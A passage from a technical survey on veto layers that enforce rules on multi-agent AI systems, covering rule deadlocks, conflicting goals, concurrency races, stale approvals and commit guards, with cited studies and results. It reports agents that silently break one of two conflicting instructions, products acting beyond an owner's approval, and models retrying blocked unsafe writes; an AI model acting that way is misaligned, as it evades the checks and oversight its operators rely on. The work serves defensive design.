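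At the start of a conversation, the customer is unverified and no case is open. The layer blocks the agent from opening a case until it has verified the customer, and from verifying the customer until it has opened a case. Both rules are sensible and the layer applies them correctly, but together they prevent any customer from getting a refund.

The deadlock check in the policy compiler NOMOS misses this because it tests one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues confirmed this by writing a file with two rules that block each other in this way, which NOMOS loaded without reporting a problem.

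A check of the whole rule set can find the problem without a solver. It starts with the tools that no rule blocks at the start of a task. It adds the facts those tools can establish, then the tools those facts unblock, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the shop, only `lookup_order` is available at the start. It establishes neither condition, so the check stops with the other three tools still blocked.

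Searching only for circular dependencies would give false alarms. If a supervisor can also open a case, the two rules still refer to each other, but the agent can verify the customer after the supervisor has opened one, and the refund can follow. The repeated procedure handles this correctly.

It can still be too optimistic if a call can use up a fact. In NOMOS, for example, a customer's "yes" covers only one change. The engineer can then ask a solver for a complete sequence of calls that finishes the task:

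$$\text{Start}(s_0) \ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}\big[\text{Allowed}(s_i,a_i) \wedge s_{i+1}=\text{Result}(s_i,a_i)\big] \ \wedge\ \text{Done}(s_k)$$

Here $a_i$ is a call, $s_i$ is the state just before it, and $k$ is the number of calls. Any solution is a working plan. If none exists for any $k$ up to 20, a longer plan might still work, but a refund that takes more than 20 calls needs attention anyway.

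NOMOS compares rules with one another to find contradictions. For example, if one rule allows address changes only while an order is pending and another allows them only after delivery, together they block every address change. If NOMOS finds such a pair while loading a rule file, it detaches both rules from the tool they restrict. This ends the deadlock but also removes both restrictions. For a tool that moves money, it seems safer to reject the file and have someone fix it.

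### Goals that agree only up to a point

Goals are harder to check than rules because they are usually in the agents' instructions rather than in the layer, and each agent may know only its own. An engineer can still write each goal as a constraint and test the constraints together.

Suppose one agent must hold spending on servers to $40 an hour, and another must run one server for every 100 requests a second. A server costs $5 an hour. If $n$ is the number of servers and $r$ the number of requests per second, the goals are

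$$G_1:\ 5n \le 40 \qquad\qquad G_2:\ 100n \ge r.$$

The obvious query, whether $G_1 \wedge G_2$ has a solution, is misleading. The solver can choose $r = 0$ and answer yes. But the agents choose only $n$, while the customers determine $r$. The engineer therefore has to ask whether some possible load leaves no acceptable number of servers:

$$\exists r\ \forall n:\ D(r) \wedge \neg(5n \le 40 \,\wedge\, 100n \ge r)$$

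The budget allows at most eight servers, which together handle 800 requests a second. The goals can therefore all be met up to that load, but not beyond it. $D(r)$ again describes what can really happen, so if the load never exceeds 600, the conflict doesn't matter. Queries containing "for all" are harder for solvers and more likely to return "unknown", though here an engineer could try each number of servers instead.

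Requirements engineers have studied such conflicts for decades. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, examined goals that are compatible in general but diverge under particular circumstances. A description of those circumstances is known as a boundary condition. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, give the definition in three parts. For goals $G_1, \dots, G_n$ and known facts $Dom$ about the setting, $B$ is a boundary condition if:

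- **Inconsistency:** $Dom$, $B$ and all the goals together have no solution.
- **Minimality:** if any one goal is dropped, the rest are consistent with $Dom$ and $B$.
- **Non-triviality:** $B$ is not simply $\neg(G_1 \wedge \dots \wedge G_n)$, the statement that at least one goal fails.

The condition "the load exceeds 800" passes all three tests. When it holds, no number of servers meets both goals. Without the budget, the second agent could run a ninth server, and without the capacity goal, the first could stay at eight. The condition also describes the outside world, so the layer can watch for it and could alert a person at 750 requests a second, before the agents start to work against each other.

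Degiovanni and colleagues use the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and be off when there is methane. Both goals can be met if the water is never high while methane is present, so an ordinary consistency check finds no conflict. Their method builds a finite graph of all the ways to satisfy the goals, then looks for situations outside it. For the pump, it produces a broader condition than "high water and methane together", and they note that such results still need to be checked for minimality. Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) later used a genetic algorithm to search for such boundary conditions in specifications that were too large for earlier methods.

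### How two agents can undo each other's work forever

Suppose the load rises to 900 and stays there. The layer's rules allow each agent to add or remove one server at a time, as long as the total stays between 2 and 20.

| Step | Agent | Action | Servers | Hourly cost | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 8 | $40 | 800 |
| 1 | Capacity agent | Adds a server | 9 | $45 | 900 |
| 2 | Budget agent | Removes a server | 8 | $40 | 800 |
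| 3 | Capacity agent | Adds a server | 9 | $45 | 900 |

This can go on indefinitely. Every call obeys the rules, and each agent can truthfully report that it has just fixed a problem. Meanwhile, the service is over budget part of the time and short of capacity the rest.

The query about joint goals predicts this. If each agent acts whenever its goal fails, the system can settle only at a number of servers that satisfies both goals. Above 800 requests a second, no such number exists, so the agents keep making changes unless something stops one of them.

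Making the $40 limit a rule would end the loop, because the layer would refuse the ninth server. But the budget would then always take priority over capacity, and someone should make that choice deliberately. A more neutral rule could escalate to a person once the number of servers has gone up and down three times in an hour under a steady load. This rule needs a history that covers both agents, because the budget agent's record contains only removals and the capacity agent's only additions. A temporal rule limited to one agent's session would not detect the loop.

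Zhang describes a similar loop inside a single agent, where correcting one value breaks a constraint the agent had already satisfied. CAAF therefore locks the parts of an answer that have passed their checks. Zhang argues that this guarantees steady progress, but the argument assumes that the constraints are consistent. If they aren't, locking may cause the agent to get stuck instead of looping, which is easier to notice.

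### SHACR: conflicts that run through the surroundings

Both server agents change the same number, so the connection between them is easy to find. Connections can be harder to find in a home, where two rules may affect each other even though neither mentions the other's device. For example, a heater rule can warm a room until another rule opens the window, which cools the room and starts the heater again.

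*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a system that looks for such conflicts before anyone turns the rules on. The system stores devices, rooms and rules in a graph, and links each device function to whatever it affects. In one example, a robot vacuum sets off a motion sensor in the hallway. Under a second rule, movement counts as a sign that someone is home, and a third rule unlocks the front door. The link from the vacuum to the sensor is in the graph but not in the text of the rules.

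SHACR was tested on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments, with the rules adapted from public collections for two smart-home platforms. Of these rules, 88 were involved in a conflict. In 38 cases, two rules sent opposite commands to one device. Another 31 cases involved a shared quantity such as temperature, and 19 involved a longer chain of devices.

| Detector | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | Harmless rules flagged (of 115) | F1 |
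|---|---|---|---|
| IoTC², a formal checker using rule text | 38 | 14 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 using rule text | 42 | 14 | 0.59 |
| SHACR: the same model with the graph | 70 | 20 | 0.79 |
| SHACR with seven worked examples in the prompt | 79 | 0 | 0.95 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses conflicts or raises false alarms. Marghalani and colleagues had to rebuild the formal checker from its published description, and it can find only opposite commands. Its 14 false alarms included pairs that are meant to give opposite commands, such as a routine that locks the door when everyone is out and a smoke alarm that unlocks it.

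The improvement from 0.59 to 0.79 is large, but the graph may not have caused it. The model given only the rule text had no information that the vacuum triggers the sensor. A plain list of such effects might have helped as much, but Marghalani and colleagues didn't test that. The score of 0.95 is also optimistic, as they acknowledge in part, because they chose four of the seven examples to match SHACR's false alarms on the same apartments.

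SHACR also lacks a solver's certainty, because it uses a language model to decide what counts as a conflict in the retrieved part of the graph, although Marghalani and colleagues describe its method as deterministic graph traversal. Without the worked examples, SHACR found 89% of the conflicts between opposite commands, 77% of those that arise through chains of devices, and only 52% of those that arise through a shared quantity, which include loops like the one between the heater and the window.

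The system proposes a repair for each conflict, and a person must approve it. The system then checks whether the two rules still send contradictory commands to a shared device. This check can't confirm the repair of the heater loop, because the commands in that loop never contradicted each other. It also doesn't detect new conflicts with a third rule. The evaluation covered only detection, so it is unknown how well the repairs work.

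A veto layer needs a list of each tool's side effects. For example, `process_refund` might also close the customer's account, while another agent must keep accounts open for a loyalty scheme. A solver can find this conflict only if the side effect is among its facts.

### Models often detect a conflict without mentioning it

It would be simpler to give an agent all the rules and goals and rely on it to report any conflict. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models report such conflicts. They wrote 100 detailed instructions for tasks such as writing emails and stories, then added requirements that contradicted the existing ones. One instruction required an email to have exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

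When He and colleagues asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, most commercial models did well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached an F1 of 87.3%, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, reached 91.5%. But when the models received the instruction without that question, they seldom mentioned the conflict. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models in this test, mentioned a conflict in only 45% of cases, asking the user what to do in 36% and openly making its own choice in 9%.

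A model that doesn't mention the conflict still has to break one of the requirements. He et al. found that it is more likely to follow the requirement that comes later in the instruction. An agent's choice between a budget and a capacity target might therefore depend on which one comes last.

Telling the models to look for conflicts helped them catch more, but it also led them to ask for clarification when there was no conflict. On instructions with one conflict, GPT-4o went from asking for clarification 1% of the time to 96%, but it also asked on 40% of the instructions that had no conflict. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the fewest needless requests, at 22%, and caught 84% of the conflicts.

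Zhang found the same failure to report a contradiction in the self-driving task. GPT-4o proposed a speed in all 30 runs and never reported that no speed could work. With a hint in the prompt to check for a paradox, it reported the contradiction in 27 of 30 runs. In CAAF, where code tests each proposed speed, the much weaker GPT-4o-mini reported the contradiction in all 30 runs without a hint. It also found a valid answer in all 20 runs of a version that had one, so it wasn't just reporting a contradiction every time.

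These models are one to two years old, and current ones may flag conflicts more often. But testing the constraints outside the agent takes little effort and doesn't depend on the agent stopping its work to report a conflict. Deciding whose goal takes priority is a separate problem.

### A goal nobody declared

None of these methods can test a goal that nobody has written down. Suppose the nightly backup needs its own server, and the whole team knows this but never documented it. The $40 budget then leaves only seven servers for customers, so the real limit is 700 requests a second. The solver will still report 800, with a proof that is correct for the goals it was given.

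Such gaps are normal. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a survey of the field, van Lamsweerde notes that goals are usually implicit, so someone has to draw them out. Analysts can list the problems with the current system and turn each into a goal, search documents and interview transcripts for words that express intentions, or ask "why" and "how" about each known requirement. Asking why the team always keeps a spare server running would probably lead someone to mention the backup.

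An LLM agent may also pursue something other than the written goal it was given. The action log can help reveal this, as well as goals missing from the list. If two agents with compatible declared goals keep reversing each other's changes at 750 requests a second, either the list is incomplete or one of the agents isn't following its goal.

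## Catching conflicts when agents act at the same time

Agents with compatible goals and consistent rules can still break a rule by acting at the same moment. Suppose a rule allows a transfer only if it keeps a team's spending for the day at or below 10 credits. The team has already spent 9, and two of its agents each propose a transfer of 1 credit.

| Step | Event | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|
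| 1 | The layer checks the first transfer, finds that 9 + 1 ≤ 10, and allows it | 9 |
| 2 | The layer checks the second transfer, finds that 9 + 1 ≤ 10, and allows it | 9 |
| 3 | The first transfer goes through | 10 |
| 4 | The second transfer goes through | 11 |

Both verdicts were correct when the layer issued them, but by step 4 the second was out of date. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this failure stale authorization, in which the system acts on a permission after the state that justified it has changed. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same danger in remembering the result of an earlier check, but here a delay of a few milliseconds is enough to make a verdict outdated.

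The choice of engine doesn't remove the problem. The total attached to a Cedar request can go out of date before the transfer happens, and a Dogwood rule in AgentCore can't add up transfers from two agents running in separate sessions.

### Why comparing writes misses the conflict

A common way to detect conflicts between concurrent operations is to compare what they write. If the first transfer takes money from Alice's account and the second from Bob's, they write to different accounts, so this comparison finds no conflict. The layer can compute the team's total by adding up the day's transfers, so the total needn't be stored anywhere.

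The conflict appears when one compares what the first transfer changes with what the rule for the second transfer read. Let $W_i$ be the information relevant to the rules that operation $i$ changes, and $R_j$ the information that the rule for operation $j$ reads. The two operations conflict if

$$W_i \cap R_j \neq \varnothing.$$

The transfer from Alice's account changes the team's total, and the rule for the transfer from Bob's account reads that total. An ordinary conflict check would not normally examine $R_j$, because the rule is in the veto layer, outside the payment system that holds the accounts.

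### Policy-state serializability

Peng and Wu adapt the standard database test for correct concurrent behaviour, which is that the outcome must match one in which the operations ran one at a time. Policy state is the changing information that the rules read, such as credits spent, stock remaining and approvals still valid. A record of finished operations satisfies policy-state serializability if there is some way to put them in a single order that meets five conditions:

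1. If one operation finished before another began, it comes earlier in the order.
2. Each verdict is the one the rules give on the policy state just before that operation's place in the order.
3. Each allowed operation has its effect at its place in the order.
4. Denied operations have no effect.
5. The order produces the same effects and the same final policy state as the real run.

Let $S_i$ be the policy state before operation $i$, $Q_i$ the facts that the rules read from it, $P_i$ the rules, and $E_i$ the effect. The verdict $d_i$ and the next state are then

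$$d_i = P_i\big(\text{req}_i,\ Q_i(S_i, \text{req}_i)\big), \qquad S_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E_i(S_i, \text{req}_i) & \text{if } d_i = \text{allow} \\ S_i & \text{if } d_i = \text{deny.} \end{cases}$$

The transfers in the budget race have only two possible orders. If Alice's comes first, the total reaches 10 and the rule must deny Bob's. If Bob's comes first, the rule must deny Alice's. The layer allowed both transfers, which matches neither order, so the run fails the test.

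The first condition matters most for revoked permissions. Suppose a manager revokes an approval at 12:00 and the veto layer allows the refund at 12:05. Without that condition, one could place the refund before the revocation and count the run as correct.

A layer can meet this definition without running operations one at a time. Transfers by teams with separate budgets can overlap, because the result is the same as running them one after the other in either order. The definition covers only timing errors, so it doesn't help with the budget and capacity agents from the server example, whose goals conflict in any order.

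### MasuGate's theorem

Peng and Wu's prototype, MasuGate, lets rules read policy state only through registered functions, such as `budget.spent(team, 24h)`. The engineers who maintain the underlying data write a contract for each function and action, naming the parts of policy state that it reads or changes. Peng and Wu call these names scopes. In the budget example, the function that reads the team's spending and the action that transfers money both have the scope `team-budget:research`.

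When an agent proposes a transfer, MasuGate collects and locks the scopes for the rules and the action. It then evaluates the rules, carries out the transfer if they allow it, and releases the locks. The second transfer needs the same lock, so MasuGate checks it only after the first has gone through. By then the total is 10, and the rule denies the second transfer.

The theorem states that every record of finished operations satisfies policy-state serializability under three assumptions:

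- **Bounded rules:** the rules are well typed, contain no loops, and read policy state only through registered functions.
- **Sound contracts:** the scopes of each operation cover everything its rules read and everything its effect reads or writes, so that $R_i^{\text{rules}} \cup R_i^{\text{effect}} \cup W_i^{\text{effect}} \subseteq \text{scopes}_i$.
- **Protected scopes:** when operations share a scope, the system runs them one after another, reserves what they need, or confirms that nothing relevant has changed. It does so before it records a verdict or carries out an effect.

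The proof assigns each allowed operation the moment its effect takes place, and each denied operation the moment the system records the denial. Sorting the operations by these moments gives the required order. Each moment falls between the start and end of its operation, so the order is consistent with real time.

The last step is to show that each verdict is right for its place in the order. If another operation could have changed something the rules read, sound contracts guarantee that it shares a scope with the operation being checked. The protection on that scope prevented the change from happening between the read and the verdict's place in the order, so the rules would give the same verdict on the state at that point.

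Most of the difficulty is now in writing the contracts correctly. If an engineer forgets to list the budget scope on the transfer action, the race comes back, and MasuGate cannot detect the omission. The guarantee also requires complete mediation of every change to the information that rules read, even changes made outside tool calls. For example, an administrator's script that adjusts the budget table directly could invalidate a verdict.

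### Reserving capacity while a person decides

Waiting for human approval can put hours between checking an action and carrying it out. Suppose a transfer needs a manager's approval when the team has spent 9 credits, and another agent spends the last credit while the manager is deciding. Carrying out the approved transfer would exceed the budget. Rechecking the rule after the approval avoids this, but then the layer blocks a transfer the manager has just approved.

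MasuGate can instead reserve the credit when it sends the request to the manager, which immediately reduces what other operations can spend. If the manager approves, the transfer uses the reserved credit exactly once, and if the manager declines, the credit becomes available again. The idea comes from escrow methods in databases.

Peng and Wu compared four ways of handling the wait while one transfer needed approval. A competing transfer needed the same credit, and 16 unrelated transfers used other budgets.

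| Method | Unrelated transfers finished before the approval | Competing transfer | Approved transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lock on everything, held during the wait | 0 of 16 | Waits | Goes through |
| Recheck after the approval | 16 of 16 | Goes through | Denied |
| Lock on the team's budget only | 16 of 16 | Waits about a second, then denied | Goes through |
| Reservation | 16 of 16 | Denied at once | Goes through |

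Reservations can block transfers unnecessarily, which this test doesn't show. If the manager declines, the layer has refused the competing transfer to protect a credit that nobody spent, and the competing agent has to ask again. That refusal satisfies the definition only if reserved credits count as unavailable in the policy state. Reservations also work only for things that can be set aside, such as money or stock. A layer can't reserve the fact that a customer is not under investigation for fraud, so it has to recheck that fact.

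Under heavy load, preserving approvals slowed other work. With 64 teams and a tenth of all transfers awaiting approval, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished within the one-second wait under reservations, compared with 18.0% under rechecking. But rechecking lost every pending approval because competing transfers used up the budgets first.

### How much goes wrong without coordination

To measure stale authorization at scale, Peng and Wu had 256 transfers compete for a budget with room for 50. When the system checked each request and carried out the transfer in separate steps, it committed about 80 on average, whether the check was a plain function or Cedar. MasuGate committed exactly 50 and denied the other 206. A single lock on everything and a database transaction with the rule written into its code each gave the same result.

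The single lock is a reasonable choice when both the check and the effect are fast. With no added delay, it was slightly faster than MasuGate, which handled 88.9 operations per second. When each operation took an extra 10 milliseconds, the single lock fell to 52.7 per second, while MasuGate handled 86.4 because operations on different budgets could overlap.

The hand-written transaction performed about as well as MasuGate, but it puts the rule inside trusted payment code. Peng and Wu made five changes to a sample policy, such as adding a limit for each agent and lengthening the time window. These required changing 18 lines of policy and four lines of trusted code in MasuGate, compared with 22 lines of trusted code in the hand-written version. Line counts from five small changes are weak evidence about maintenance in general, though a policy reviewer would plausibly rather read the 18 lines.

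A larger test simulated purchasing, with limits on daily costs, team budgets and stock. It compared MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and another governance tool, Omnigent. Out of 256 purchases, the Microsoft toolkit committed 71.6 on average, of which 59.0 were valid. Omnigent committed 107.6, of which 66.2 were valid, and MasuGate committed 70.6, all valid.

The Microsoft toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit, because its cost counter checks the limit and adds the charge in one step. Its errors involved team budgets and stock, which Peng and Wu had set up to be checked separately, before the database writes. Someone could connect the same tool more carefully, so the comparison is better evidence about this common arrangement than about the product. Peng and Wu ran all their tests with scripts instead of language models, which is enough to test the coordination but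 not to measure how often real agents collide.

External services such as payment providers are harder to handle because they can't take part in the shop's database transaction, and keeping a transaction open during a network call is usually a bad idea. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the money first, sending the payment with an identifier so that repeated requests count only once, and then using or releasing the reservation depending on the result. MasuGate doesn't implement this yet, so whoever builds the refund layer would have to.

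### Testing for change or testing for safety

An agent may read a record and then plan for minutes before it proposes a write. Locking the record for that long would block everyone else. The alternative is to let others change the record and attach a condition to the agent's write, which the database checks in the same step as the write.

*ShiftGuard* is a test system that Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, built to compare such conditions, which they call commit guards. In one of its 16 operations, an agent wants to promote a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset, to the version in general use. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation and that its record is at version 17. In simplified form, the write can carry either of these conditions:

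```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'sales' AND version = 17;

UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 'sales' AND validation = 'PASSED'
  AND policy = 'ALLOWED' AND integrity = 'OK' AND NOT promoted;
```

A version guard tests whether the record has changed, and a predicate guard tests whether the promotion is still safe. If the snapshot fails a new validation, its version becomes 18 and both guards block the write. If someone updates an audit field, the version also becomes 18, but the promotion is still safe, so only the version guard blocks the write. Zheng and colleagues also tested an epoch guard, which blocks the write if anything in the system has changed, even an unrelated monitoring note.

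The experiment forced a change between reading and writing in every trial where the method left a gap between the two. Of the 3,520 trials for each method, 1,600 involved a harmless change.

| Method | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe writes (all trials) | Task safely done (all trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | None | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Check, then write as a separate step | None | 45.5% | 54.5% |
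| Epoch guard | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | None | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80% figure comes from the test's design, in which four fifths of the harmless changes altered the record's version. In a real system, the figure would depend on how often people edit records without affecting the action. The ranking is more general because a version guard has to block every edit to the record, including harmless ones.

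The second row of the table shows worse results than normal use would produce. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts led to unsafe writes with a check just before the write, compared with up to 66% without any check. A separate check just before the write therefore removes most of the risk from ordinary traffic, but it leaves a gap that somebody could exploit by timing a change. Putting a condition inside the write closes that gap and adds well under a millisecond.

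### Version numbers and approvals that mislead

A version guard needs the number of the version the agent saw. Zheng and colleagues found that the easy method, having the model include this number in its tool call, is unsafe. They replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open-weight models, and 4.9% of the decisions resulted in unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. If it saw version 17 but writes 18, and a failed validation has just moved the record to version 18, the guard finds a match and allows the promotion.

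When the system itself recorded the version as it served the data, the same proposals produced no unsafe writes. Models that copied the version number correctly caused few errors, so a frontier model would probably do better than Phi-4-mini. But the model still writes that number as an argument, like the order date in AWS's refund example, and a layer can easily keep its own record.

A version check can pass even after the owner has revoked an approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a case in which an agent prepares a software deployment and the owner then revokes its only approval. The software hasn't changed, so the version check passes and the deployment goes ahead. In coding tasks with three frontier models, a publishing service that checked only versions accepted all 12 production writes whose approval the owner had revoked, while a service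 that also checked the approval at the time of each write accepted none of them.

Checking the approval and the version separately can fail too. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for a support ticket at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still active, and approval 4 refers to the current version. A layer that looks for an active approval and, separately, for an approval of the current version will find both, although nobody currently approves changing version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to satisfy every condition at once:

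$$\exists\, \text{approval } J\ \ \forall\, \text{conditions } c:\ J \text{ satisfies } c.$$

The approval must also match the exact action, including its target and contents. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories from three commercial agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the product still relied on an approval after the facts behind it had changed, for example because a script had been rewritten. Only these five were timing problems. When one service stores approvals and another makes the change, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation for the exact action. The reservation expires after a while, and the write uses it up.

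### What an incomplete condition lets through

A predicate guard is only as good as its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues deleted one clause at a time and replayed the same proposals:

| Deleted clause | Decisions that led to an unsafe write |
|---|---|
| Policy allows the action | 8.0% |
| The resource is in the right state | 6.4% |
| The effect hasn't already happened | 4.0% |
| The data is intact | 0.0% |

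The last clause is necessary, even though removing it alone let no cases with damaged data through in these tests. In every such case, part of the effect had already happened, so the clause about repeated effects caught it. Deleting both clauses let such cases through. Testing rules by removing one at a time can therefore make a useful rule appear redundant.

They also tried five hazards that the conditions didn't mention:

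- deleting a file that another job has just started to use
- granting a role after its approval has expired
- promoting a snapshot after someone has promoted a newer one
- replacing a credential while another replacement is under way
- adding workers after the quota has run out.

The predicate guard let all five hazards through in every trial. The version and epoch guards blocked three of them, because those three happened to alter the record. The other two, the newly used file and the exhausted quota, got past all three guards because the relevant data was in other tables. A guard that blocks on any change to the record still gives some protection against conditions nobody thought of, which is an argument for using it on rare and dangerous actions.

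Adding the missing condition only partly fixed the file deletion. Zheng and colleagues extended the write to require that no job refers to the file, which worked when the new reference was already in the database. But when the other job was still adding its reference as the deletion began, the database checked the condition against an older view of the data, and all 100 deletions were unsafe. Making both operations lock the file's record first, the same approach as MasuGate's shared scope, fixed this and raised the median deletion time only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

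A similar gap opens when the permission check runs in a different system from the write. When a permission revocation was timed to fall between the check and the write, 9.1% of trials led to unsafe writes, even though the write still had its other conditions attached.

The guard's message to the agent affects how often the agent proposes an unsafe write again. After a correct block, the models retried the same unsafe write in 48.2% of cases when the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 26.6% with the current record, 5.2% when the message also reported that a safety condition had failed, and 1.6% when it named the condition. These were small models, and the guard would have blocked the repeated attempts anyway.

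### Write skew and checks on the whole state

The budget race is a case of write skew, in which two operations each preserve a condition on their own but break it together while writing to different places. For a condition $I$, a starting state $s$ and actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, write skew is possible when

$$I(s),\quad I(a_1(s)) \quad\text{and}\quad I(a_2(s)) \quad\text{all hold, but } I \text{ fails once both actions have taken effect.}$$

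*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 budget from which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Either purchase is acceptable alone, but together they cost $105,000.

Write skew can occur without a shared number. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) describes a coding agent that finds no remaining uses of a definition and deletes it. At the same time, a second agent sees the definition and adds code that uses it in another file. The two edits merge without a textual conflict, but the program breaks. The paper proposes recording everything each task reads and writes, which it calls the task's footprint. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes.

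They tested the effect of ignoring such dependencies on a change to the web framework Django. Running some of the subtasks in parallel, following only the planned order, took about 40% less time than running them one by one but introduced errors. They then gave the failed plan to the planning model, which added the missing dependencies. The new plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running everything in sequence.

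Sterling's system, Agentic Redux, prevents write skew by letting only one program change the shared state. Each agent sees only the part of the state it needs and sends proposals to this program, which Sterling calls the meta-agent. The meta-agent computes the full state a proposal would produce, checks every invariant against it, and makes the change only if all of them hold. It doesn't need a language model to do this. In the budget example, it accepts the $45,000 purchase, calculates that the second purchase would bring spending to $105,000, and rejects it.

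The main theorem says that if the starting state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the system can reach. The proof is by induction. Only the meta-agent can change the state, and it never moves to a state that breaks an invariant. Write skew would break an invariant, so it cannot occur. This holds whatever the agents propose, even if they hallucinate or follow planted instructions. An LLM generated about 90% of the appendix containing the formal proofs, but the central argument is short enough to check by hand.

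The invariants test only the resulting state, so a rule about order, such as "approval before refund", works only if the state includes a record of the approval. The guarantee doesn't cover invariants that fail to express what people meant, or changes made by a human supervisor, who can override the invariants. The extended proof assumes that all other activity stops while the supervisor decides. In Peng and Wu's approval test, a lock of that kind let none of the 16 unrelated transfers finish. Otherwise, having a single program make every decision is less of a bottleneck than it sounds, because the language models do their slow work before the proposal arrives.

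For a refund layer, Agentic Redux and MasuGate can give the same protection. Agentic Redux is easier to reason about because nobody has to list what each rule reads. MasuGate lets more work run in parallel but depends on those lists being complete.

### A catalogue of concurrency anomalies

Some timing errors don't involve a rule at all. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes five, most of them close relatives of known database problems:

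| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent reads a trip date of 14 June. While it writes the booking request, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the 14th. |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to call a tool, and someone removes the tool before the call. |
| Causal cascade | An agent acts on a plan, a supervisor then withdraws the plan, and the result of the action remains in use. |
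| Tool-effect reordering | An agent issues calls to create a database and then open it to users, but the second call finishes first. |
| Split view | Two agents read the same record from two copies, one of which is out of date. |

Khan wrote detectors for the first four and used computer-checked proofs to show that each matches its formal specification. The proofs establish that the detectors recognise the right patterns in a log, but not how often those patterns occur in practice.

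The measured rates depend almost entirely on the workload. With GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1% of sessions where one agent planned and another carried out the plan, 35% where three agents handled a support ticket, and 100% where two agents edited and reviewed the same document. The editing task guaranteed stale generation because both agents had to read the document before either wrote to it. Khan designed the workloads to produce different rates and doesn't present the rates as estimates for real systems.

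Less artificial tests suggest the same cause. Khan ran six scenarios modelled on published examples for agent developers. Stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions of the one scenario with a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. It also appeared in none of the 600 logs that Khan could convert from a public collection of multi-agent runs, but few of those runs had agents reading and writing shared data in the pattern it requires. A team whose agents only pass messages to each other may therefore face little risk from this anomaly.

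Some stale readings don't affect an agent's decision. Khan gave agents the up-to-date value and checked whether their decisions changed. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33. The editor's changed in none of 100, because the editor wrote its text without relying on what it had read.

Existing software has such faults. In a test of Letta, a system that lets agents share a block of memory, four agents added notes to the same block at once over six rounds, and 18 of the 24 notes disappeared. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, runs the tool calls from a single model response in parallel. In 24 of 33 responses whose calls depended on each other, the calls took effect in the wrong order, sometimes opening a database to users before it existed. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, but the framework and the order of the model's calls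 were real. Running the calls one after another removed the problem.

The conversation log looked correct in all 33 cases because LangGraph lists the results in the order the model issued the calls. Anyone checking for this fault has to record when each effect took place.

Preventing stale generation also requires knowing what the agent read, which is harder than knowing what a rule read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that logs every piece of shared data an agent requests and rejects a write if any of that data has since changed. For example, if an agent writes a migration script for one type of database and another agent then switches the project to a different type, the server rejects the script and the first agent has to read the new setting.

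Within a single step, however, the log captured only 26.1% of the shared data that agents used. Most of the rest was already in their context from earlier steps. A log kept for the whole session covered nearly everything the agents said they had used, but they often named data they hadn't used, and Khan puts the true coverage below 70%. A veto layer can record every fact it uses to check its own rules, because it looks up those facts itself.

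## Deciding which agent gives way

Once the layer has found a conflict, it still has to resolve it. When two transfers compete for the last credit, one agent has to wait, change its plan or accept a refusal. Deny-overrides doesn't help, because it settles disagreements between rules about a single call, and here each call would be acceptable without the other. The main options are:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs |
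|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Every agent in the queue gets a turn, if each job ends | Urgent work waits behind trivial work |
| Fixed priority | Important work goes first | Other agents may wait forever |
| Locking | The same result as running the agents one at a time | Agents wait while another agent's model thinks, and may block each other |
| Abort and retry | The same result as running the agents one at a time | The losing agent discards its work |
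| Repair by the affected agent | The same result, if the model judges the conflict correctly | Mistakes by the model; every change needs a way to undo it |
| Joint optimisation | The highest total value, according to the stated values | The layer must collect the requests first and trust the values |
| Negotiation | Both agents accept the result, if they reach one | Many messages and unpredictable outcomes |
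| Human decision | A person answers for the choice | Minutes or hours of waiting |

### Queues, priorities and starvation

A first-come, first-served rule requires no information about the agents' goals. In MasuGate, for instance, the transfer that takes the lock first gets the last credit. But if the layer refuses the later call and makes the agent resubmit it, the agent loses its place in line, and a competitor running on a faster model may get in first every time.

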